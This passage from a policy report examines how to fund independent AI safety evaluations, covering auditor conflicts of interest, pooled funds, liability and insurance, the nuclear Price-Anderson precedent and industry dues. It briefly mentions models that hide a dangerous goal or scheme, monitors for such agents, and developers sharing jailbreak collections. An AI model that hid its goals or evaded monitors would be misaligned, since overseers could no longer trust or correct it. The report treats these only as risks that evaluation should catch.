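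Unlike the lottery used in Gujarat, competition lets the committee match specialists to difficult tasks, but it also gives evaluators a reason to please the committee and to bid low. A lottery among qualified bidders, at a fixed price, would reduce both problems.

The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, when it delivered its evidence and when it submitted its final report. Payment would depend on whether qualified people had followed the agreed plan. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

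Payment in stages could give developers a new way to put pressure on evaluators. If a small evaluator is due $1.5 million when it finishes collecting data and the developer delays access for three months, the evaluator might run short of cash and settle for less data. The fund should pay for the stage once the evaluator has documented that the developer withheld access. Kalkar and colleagues already propose that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid finding and that an arbitrator should settle disputes over access, so this rule would be a small addition to their proposal.

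### Earlier models for such a fund

| Model | Who pays | Compulsory? | What separates payers from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Public companies and stockbrokers | Yes | The board inspects auditors and doesn't answer to the companies |
| Health Effects Institute | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | No | Separate committees oversee and review the research |
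| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | No | A trust holds the money and employs the board's members |
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed in 2025) | Developers, with some donations | No | The fund chooses and pays the assessors |

Congress created the PCAOB after Enron collapsed. Its fees are compulsory, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, oversees it. Kalkar and colleagues treat it as a precedent for their fund, and it shows that a law can make thousands of companies pay for oversight. But the fees pay for inspecting auditors, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a better model for the re-checks than for the fund as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI and, separately, an urgent search for ways to make auditors less dependent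 on the companies that pay them.

The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution affects health. Government and industry fund it jointly, so neither side can easily dismiss its results as the other's propaganda. But it mostly studies questions that affect all vehicle makers, and a finding about diesel exhaust doesn't single out one company the way a report on one developer's model would. Its funding arrangement is a closer match for shared AI safety work, such as developing better tests.

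Meta set up its Oversight Board to hear appeals against its content moderation decisions. It put $130 million, enough for six years, into a trust and can't take the money back. No one can end a board member's contract early without the trustees' consent. This protects members from retaliation while the money lasts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. A developer could set up a similar trust for its evaluators without waiting for a law. The trust would need to hold several years' funding at all times to be of much use, because evaluators would become more cautious each time it ran low.

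In Tech Policy Press, Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would pool money from several developers. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the two estimated would come to $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of developers, would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would move to another company after a set period.

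Six companies that each spent $100 billion would provide $300 million a year under this formula, more than twice the high-case budget. But developers that rent chips have far less capital spending than cloud companies that own them. Anthropic would owe only about $9 million a year at its spending rate in the first half of 2026, even if all its spending on computing and infrastructure counted. The fund would also be voluntary, so developers could stop contributing after a damaging report. Still, it would need far fewer new institutions than the compulsory version and could start much sooner.

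### What the new laws say about payment

| Law | Who must have a review | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large developers, every year from 2028 | The developer, which also hires the auditor |
| California SB 813 (2026) | Nobody | No compulsory payer |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill, 2026) | The largest developers, every six months | Unclear |

Illinois has AI developers pay their own auditors, with restrictions. From January 2028, each large developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have shown technical expertise in AI safety. It may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit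 requirements*.

Those rules would exclude some obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses the auditor every year. An auditor can receive its full fee for a critical report and then lose next year's contract because of it. That loss accounts for the whole $4 million in the earlier example. Illinois could fix much of this without a fund by requiring a contract of, say, four years that the developer can't cancel or renew. The auditor would then have no renewal to protect, though it might still want work from other developers.

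California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law lets evaluators apply to a state agency for designation as IVOs if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that no company has to get a review from an IVO. For now, whoever wants a review, usually the developer, will presumably pay for it. The designation might make shopping around less harmful by excluding the weakest evaluators, but a developer can still choose the most lenient of those that qualify.

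Under the proposed FRONTIER AI Act, the Department of Commerce would license IVOs to review the largest developers twice a year. Kalkar and colleagues' overview of the bill covers who needs a review and who issues licences, but not who pays. If the final law doesn't settle this, developers will probably hire their own IVOs, as in Illinois. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depended on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

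Legislators can also weaken evaluators' incentives by accident. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would encourage more evaluators to enter the field, but reduce the $30 million that the evaluator in the earlier example risked by keeping quiet. In Connecticut's pilot programme, companies that pass a review can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which makes a favourable report more valuable to them. Both provisions would be safer if someone re-checked the evaluators' work.

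### Would a fund make things worse?

A single fund could be slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure cited by Kalkar and colleagues. If collecting bids, holding committee meetings and settling objections took three months, a newer model would often be out before the review began. The fund could avoid this by assigning a team to each developer for two years, instead of taking bids for every model. The team would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived, and its fixed term would limit how friendly it became with the staff.

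A fund with a monopoly would also have great power over evaluators, because an evaluator that fell out with it would have no other funder. Evaluators might avoid findings that embarrassed the government or the licensing body. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. But several competing funds would let developers join the most lenient one, much as American banks could once choose their regulator. It seems better to have one compulsory fund and let donors and governments pay for their own reviews, as long as the law gives those reviewers access too.

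The shortage of evaluators is a more immediate problem. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the high-case budget was based on 36 reviewers inside companies and 60 more people to build and run tests. A lottery needs several qualified candidates for each job. If only three organisations can assess whether a model is hiding its intentions, and two have recently worked for the developer, only one candidate is left.

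Lack of staff already affects the quality of the work. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the investigators said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More money should help over time. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. But its investors will expect large contracts, and developers are the customers with the most to spend.

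Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and developers' safety staff share friends, employers and ideas about which risks matter. A lottery or a fixed fee wouldn't change that, but grants to new evaluators from other fields might, which is a reason to protect the fund's third account when money is short. Until there are enough evaluators, it would make sense to use a lottery for routine reviews, which more organisations can do, and to assign the few specialists directly.

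The third danger is that people will trust a clean report too much. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and an honest review finds half of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, 95 get a clean report, and five of those are flawed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 5%. If the developer responds by using the model twice as widely, the expected harm is about the same as without a review.

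If evaluators, hoping to keep their clients, reported only one in five of the flaws they found, they would report a flaw in one model out of 100. Nine of the 99 clean reports, or 9%, would be wrong, so the public would learn almost nothing from the review. Readers couldn't tell these clean reports from honest ones, so re-checks are worth paying for even if most evaluators are trustworthy.

Legal audits can mislead in another way. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, so a company could pass by carefully following a poor safety plan. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make clear how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.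 Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, for instance after the developer changes the model.

These objections are reasons to build a fund in stages, starting with routine reviews and a generous budget for re-checks. They are weaker reasons to keep the auditee-pays model, which has the same shortage of evaluators and the same risk of false assurance.

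### Warning signs

A funder, journalist or legislator can often spot a compromised arrangement from its published terms:

- The evaluator wants something else from the developer. Accenture sells Claude to its clients. Transluce and OpenAI both hope to carry out a second, broader assessment in early 2027, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms.
- The developer chooses the people. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and decide which employees they may talk to, according to Mother Jones.
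- Employees are afraid to speak to evaluators. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, one of them told of former colleagues who now worry about talking to outsiders.
- The evaluator needs permission to publish, or can't tell readers that the developer has removed something.
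- The evaluator could become part of the company. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report that thezvi cites.
- Part of the fee depends on the conclusion, including a bonus for each failure found.
- Results cluster just on the safe side of a threshold, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat.
- The report describes what the evaluator tested, but not what it asked to see and didn't get.
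- Nobody ever repeats any of the work.

A developer may have good reasons to redact a description of its model's design, and a small evaluator may need a second contract to survive. But an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish and also relies on the developer for its next contract is in a much weaker position, because it can lose money for a critical report that the public never sees.

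## Using liability and insurance to make developers pay

A levy or pooled fund collects money and then spends it on safety. Liability works without a fund, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to spend its own money on preventing that harm.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost it $1 billion in damages, an expected loss of $10 million a year. One safeguard costs $1 million a year and lowers the chance to 0.6%, which saves $4 million. Another costs the same and lowers it to 0.45%, saving $1.5 million. A third would lower it only to 0.4%, saving $500,000 for another $1 million, so the developer stops at two. In general, it chooses the spending x that minimises

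x + p(x) · h

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm. The developer keeps spending until the next dollar would save less than a dollar of expected damages. This level of spending is also best for society, provided the developer would pay for all of h.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $400 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $40 million a year. A programme that halved the risk would be worth $250 million a year to society but at most $20 million to the developer. If the programme cost $100 million a year, the developer would have no financial reason to run it.

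A court can't make a company pay more than it has, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that companies that can't cover the full harm they might cause may spend too little on care and take on projects they would otherwise reject. Growth only partly solves this. At Anthropic's June 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the exposure in the example would be about $97 million, still less than a fifth of the expected harm. Even that figure is too high, because much of a developer's value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could wipe out.

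The problem is smaller if developers are liable only for negligence, meaning that they took less care than the law requires. Suppose a developer faces $40 million in expected liability, and the law requires a $30 million programme that would halve the risk. Under strict liability, where a developer pays however careful it was, the programme would save it only $20 million. Under negligence, a developer that runs the programme isn't liable, so it would spend $30 million to avoid the full $40 million. But this works only if courts can tell which precautions were reasonable, and a $100 million programme still wouldn't be worth it to the developer.

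A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover in the example would cost at least $500 million a year, and $460 million of that would pay for damage the company could otherwise leave its victims to bear.

### Compulsory insurance and financial guarantees

Governments could require developers to carry liability insurance, as nearly every US state requires of drivers. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't.

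To adapt one of his examples, take a start-up with $100 million that could cause $1 billion in harm. Lowering the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves it $100,000 in expected damages. If it must carry $500 million of cover and the insurer notices the improvement, its premium falls by $500,000. If the insurer can't detect it, the premium stays the same, and a fully insured start-up would have no financial reason to reduce the risk. Insurers can easily check whether a developer has installed a monitoring system, but it is harder to check whether its staff take the warnings seriously.

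Compulsory insurance does little to increase what victims could collect from the largest developers unless it covers losses beyond what those companies could pay themselves. A company worth $400 billion can already pay a $1 billion claim, so requiring it to carry $1 billion of cover mainly adds an outside inspector, the insurer.

Another option is a financial guarantee, such as money in a trust or a bank's promise to pay. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid claims by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell found that requiring a minimum level of assets doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful, but it can exclude companies whose work would do more good than harm. The best minimum in his model is therefore always lower than the full harm. Most start-ups couldn't provide a $10 billion guarantee, though Google could.

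Trout favours a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, would insure a few major companies. Trout would bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using captives, according to a 2026 report by the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Captives often pass some of their risk to outside reinsurers, but the developer still bears the rest, and that retained risk gives no outsider a reason to inspect the developer.

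*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government provide compulsory cover for harms too large for any private insurer and charge each developer according to its risk. In the example, covering the unpaid $4.6 trillion would cost $460 million a year. This fee is close to Pigou's tax on harm and has the same weakness, which is that it depends on an uncertain estimate of the risk. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the right fee would be only $46 million. Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring system designed to reward honest answers.

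Weil (2026) suggests in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that courts could also award punitive damages after near misses. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of a near miss that reached court, damages of $50 billion would give it an expected cost of $500 million, the full amount in the example. The developer could pay $50 billion, unlike $5 trillion, but it would have a strong reason to hide near misses.

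### Sharing the bill that one developer can't pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other leading developers should cover the rest. A formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue would set each developer's share according to how risky it was. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that fails.

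Suppose six developers are each worth $400 billion and each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $5 trillion in damage. Victims of a catastrophe could now collect up to $2.4 trillion instead of $400 billion. Each developer's expected bill rises from $40 million to $240 million a year, and $200 million of that depends on what the other five do.

This gives developers a reason to watch one another. If one of them could halve its risk for $60 million a year, it still wouldn't do so alone, because it would save only $20 million. The other five would save $100 million between them, so they could afford to pay for the work. They could also make the work a condition of joining a mutual insurance scheme, which Friedman suggests as one way for developers to protect themselves.

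Shared liability would also make shared detection more valuable to developers. Suppose a monitoring system costs $50 million a year and lowers every developer's risk by 10%. The six developers would together save $24 million under ordinary liability, too little to justify buying it, but $144 million under shared liability. Free riding would still be a problem, because each developer would save only $24 million and so wouldn't buy the system alone. If the system cost $20 million, a single developer would gain by building it.

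Under this rule, even a developer that made its own models perfectly safe would face an expected bill of $200 million for harm caused by the others. Basing shares on risk could lower a careful developer's bill in smaller disasters. If the damage were $600 billion, the other five would owe the $200 billion that the developer that caused it couldn't pay. With equal shares, each would owe $40 billion. With risk-based shares, a developer with half the usual weight would owe about $22 billion. But the formula Friedman suggests mostly measures size, so a large, careful developer might get no discount. In a $5 trillion catastrophe, all six would lose everything regardless of their weights.

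Friedman would normally make the responsible developer exhaust its own money before others contribute, so that it couldn't take risks at its rivals' expense. He also considers a lower threshold, because bankrupting a developer could disrupt its safety work or let a less careful company buy its assets. But with a threshold of $100 billion, a developer that caused $400 billion in damage could leave others to pay $300 billion. He suggests treating their payments as loans that the developer would have to repay.

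Collusion is another danger. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive US antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption could also protect agreements to delay products or shut out a new competitor. Developers that split the cost of a disaster would also have a shared interest in denying that AI caused it. Paying an independent evaluator that also reported to a regulator would be safer than having developers inspect one another in private.

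### The nuclear precedent

The US nuclear industry has shared liability in this way for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of large commercial reactors must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, up to a limit. They must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

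| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners pay for the second layer only if an accident requires it, so they don't have to keep billions of dollars in a fund. Even then, they owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. This protects them from a sudden large bill, but victims might have to wait nearly seven years for the full amount.

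The first layer is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

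The nuclear industry also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself after Three Mile Island (Arbel, 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). This is encouraging for shared liability, though fear after the accident may have been reason enough to create the institute.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the owners don't pay for damage above it. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the system gives victims an assured source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not.

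The size of the subsidy depends on how likely the worst accidents are. If a reactor had a 1 in a million chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage above the cap would be only about $84,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be $8.4 million a year, several times the insurance premium.

The insurer AIUC, where Trout works, helped draft an AI version. CSIS describes it as about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then a government backstop. The table applies this to the six developers in the earlier example, assuming a $30 billion pool and a nuclear-style cap on everything above it.

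| Rule | Most that developers and insurers would pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe | Each developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $400 billion | $40 million |
| Shared liability without a cap | $2.4 trillion | $240 million |
| Nuclear-style pool with a cap | $30.5 billion | About $3 million |

The cap would therefore make developers less careful about catastrophes than ordinary liability does now. Legislators could copy the pool without the cap, so the responsible developer would still have to pay as much as it could of any damages above $30.5 billion.

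Developers in the pool might be unable to pay after an accident. Each would owe $5 billion, possibly just as governments shut down its models and its share price collapsed. Nuclear operators spread smaller bills over far more reactors. An AI pool should therefore collect some of the money in advance or require bank guarantees.

### What insurers offer and exclude

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025, according to CSIS. That is less than 0.1% of the value of the $400 billion company in the example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The head of the insurer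 Testudo said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that no such cover exists.

Smaller policies exist, mostly for businesses that use AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla up to $25 million. Meanwhile, ordinary business insurers are preparing to stop covering AI risks. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim that merely alleges it used AI.

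Few insurers have applied the exclusions so far. AIG, for example, has obtained the option to use them but told regulators it has no current plans to do so. More than 90% of insured AI risk is still "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes it. Insurers can't charge for a risk they haven't noticed, so silent cover gives policyholders no incentive to be careful.

### Why private cover is limited

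Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe. Suppose six developers have operated for four years without one. Those 24 company-years are consistent with any annual risk up to about 12% per company, at the usual 95% confidence level. The fair price for $1 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from $100,000 a year, if the risk is 1 in 10,000, to $120 million, if it is 12%. The record is an even weaker guide to future risk because next year's models will be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

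More data would not solve the problem of correlated losses. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. Its expected payout is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million. But if every customer relies on the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

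To be sure it could pay, the insurer would need about $10 billion in reserve. If investors wanted an 8% annual return on that money, premiums would have to cover $800 million a year on top of the $100 million in expected losses, making them nine times the expected losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

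Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom CSIS quotes, expect worries about AI's insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They may be right about everyday errors, since insurers built a market for cyberattack insurance, though it took about 20 years. But that market is weak evidence that anyone will cover a $5 trillion catastrophe.

### Could insurers fund evaluations?

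Weil argues that insurers would judge AI safety better than auditors hired by developers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894. Car insurers still fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs crash tests. An AI insurer could similarly pay an outside evaluator, who would then be working for a client that wants accurate results.

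Some AI insurers already require evaluations. AIUC covers only customers that meet its safety standard for AI agents, and outside testers check them every quarter. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. Other underwriters ask for bias tests and evaluation results, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). But these checks mainly apply to businesses that sell or use AI products. Insurers show little sign of funding the kind of work METR does inside the leading developers.

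The sums help explain why. If a developer pays 3% a year for $300 million of cover and the insurer spends 5% of the premium on inspections, inspections would receive $450,000 a year, less than the cost of one evaluator in the high-case budget. At those rates, funding the whole $23 million per developer would take about $15 billion of cover, 50 times as much as OpenAI reportedly had.

Insurers also have little reason to look for the worst dangers. An insurer that has promised to pay at most $1 billion has an expected loss of only $100,000 a year from the 1 in 10,000 catastrophe, compared with $10 million from a 2% chance of an ordinary $500 million claim. It would therefore direct its inspectors to the ordinary risks. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect extreme risks, but argues that many of the same precautions reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. The Hugging Face breach supports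 this point, since better containment would help against both small and large accidents. Precautions against ordinary accidents would probably help less with a model that behaves well in ordinary use but hides a dangerous goal.

The history of cyber insurance is discouraging too. Schwarcz and Wolff, whose research CSIS summarises, found that insurers competed on price, enforced shallow security requirements and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. CSIS concludes that AI needs better verification from the start and recommends licensed IVOs. Fathom, which developed the IVO model, sponsored the CSIS report and had an interest in that recommendation.

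Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that an insurance requirement probably won't work unless developers face real liability, since an insurer that never expects a claim gains nothing from inspections. Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For catastrophic risks, a levy or public budget would still have to pay for most of the testing, because the insurer has so little of its own money at stake.

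## Sharing the cost of common detection systems and international coordination

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent accidents with its own models, but little reason to pay for a system that mostly protects other people. As a result, four jobs are underfunded: keeping databases of AI incidents, passing warnings between companies, monitoring the largest computing clusters, and checking that states keep their agreements. Companies can share much of the cost of the databases and warnings through membership dues. Monitoring clusters and checking agreements involve inspecting activity in other countries, so states will probably have to split most of that cost.

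### How industry dues work

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members' fees pay for it, and a board of members' representatives oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. To join, a company has to show that it can build leading models and has a record of safety work. It also has to promise at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership*.

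The sums are small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. If all of the $3 million came from dues and the six members paid equally, each paid $500,000, about 2% of the $23 million per developer in the high-case oversight budget. At first, the Forum spent less than it received. Its 2024 tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, shows expenses of about $1 million.

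The three-year promise makes it harder for a member to stop paying after a disagreement. But each voting member appoints one director, so the companies that pay decide what the Forum does. This arrangement is reasonable for a group that writes guidance and passes on warnings, but it would be a bad way to run a body that had to criticise its members.

Other industries have used dues for this purpose for decades. American banks set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center in 1999, and it charges members according to their size. A large bank pays more than a small one for similar warnings, but it gains from the small bank's membership because criminals often try the same attack on both. The equivalent centre for American state and local governments relied on federal money for years, then started charging fees when that support ended in September 2025. A town that can't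 afford the fees may miss warnings that would have protected its neighbours too.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its model is FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It might write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, and could start by early 2027, according to a Chinese news report (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks most of the money should come from industry (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

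FINRA can charge substantial fees because stockbrokers must join it to deal with the public. No law requires companies to join the planned AI body, and its organisers haven't decided who its members will be. Without compulsory membership, it would depend on goodwill, as the Forum does, but would have a larger budget to fund.

### What happened to the AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founding companies also set up a pooled research fund, the AI Safety Fund, in October 2023 with Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Together they put in about $12 million, so the four companies paid at most about $3 million each on average.

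The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One early grant helped SecureBio, a nonprofit, build a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. The second round paid for work such as monitors for AI agents that may be scheming and tests of agents' hacking skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that this round drew more than 100 proposals, so the fund wasn't small for lack of applicants.

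The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund. The fund had asked for second-round proposals in late 2024 but did not award the grants until November 2025.

The two rounds leave the fund at most $2.8 million, before running costs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the "remaining funds" are reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems, which suggests that the fund is running down. The fund's founders paid once and had no obligation to pay again.

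The change of manager also weakened the fund's independence. The Meridian Institute gave evaluators some distance from the companies as a group, which the Forum can't provide because it is the companies' own trade body. Apollo Research refuses grants from the companies it tests, yet in the second round it received one from the fund, which OpenAI and Anthropic had helped finance and the Forum now managed. Pooling the money does prevent any single company from taking credit for the grant or withdrawing it.

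### Members who take more than they share

Dues can pay for a secure channel, but members also have to share information through it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from outsiders, and dangerous new capabilities. They may use what they receive only for safety and security. By early 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), among other things, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum judges the results promising, but it hasn't published how much each member contributed.

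Companies have good reasons not to share their findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the fear of penalties, lawsuits and losing ground to competitors. Suppose that sharing a finding costs a developer $50,000 in staff time and legal checks, and that the finding is worth $100,000 to each of the other five members. The developer would spend $50,000 to create $500,000 of value and receive none of that value.

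The Forum could raise every member's dues by $60,000 and pay a $60,000 rebate to each member that shares a useful finding. A member that shares would spend $50,000 doing so and get its extra dues back, while a member that doesn't share would lose $60,000. Members might submit trivial findings to collect the rebate, so someone independent would have to check whether other members had used the findings.

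Cutting off members that share little would be a stronger incentive, but it would leave their customers unprotected. It would be better to send urgent warnings to everyone, including developers that aren't members, and reserve the larger collections of data and tools for members that contribute. Warning non-members is important because none of the Forum's six current members is Chinese, and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, isn't a member either. The Forum plans to try sharing with some outside developers.

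### Antitrust limits

Competitors that exchange information also have to avoid breaking antitrust law. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to be a problem if it was properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this is a useful model for AI, but only for sharing similar technical information. A developer takes fairly little legal risk by telling its rivals about a new jailbreak, but if it tells them that it will hold back its next model until March, they may appear to be fixing output.

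US officials have shown little interest in granting an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department can also review a plan in advance and say whether it would object, and this process would suit a common database or testing programme.

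Official approval wouldn't stop private lawsuits. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). An industry body therefore needs money for lawyers and for staff who can remove commercial details from warnings before they go out. The Forum's revenue is $3 million a year, so one serious lawsuit could use up much of its budget.

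### Paying for an incident database

Dues are less suited to funding a database of serious incidents, because members may not want a full record of their failures and the public needs reports from companies that would never join. The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing, which is continuous and goes in all directions, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event. It warns that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a legal duty to report.

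Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and others report safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA, unlike the FAA, can't punish pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting a mistake. An AI supervisor could likewise use part of its fee income to pay a separate body to collect reports of near misses, while companies reported serious incidents to the supervisor itself.

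The cost of the database depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If companies file 2,000 reports a year and each takes an analyst one day, the database needs about nine analysts, who would cost $3.2 million at $350,000 each. A vague definition that brought in 20,000 reports would require 91 analysts and $32 million, and the serious cases would be harder to find. Acting on the reports would need a separate budget.

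### How the list of software flaws nearly lost its funding

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that everyone who has to fix it knows which flaw is meant. Security teams around the world use the list for free. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it under contract to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

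In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire with no replacement. For about a day, nobody outside the government knew whether the programme would continue. CISA then used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

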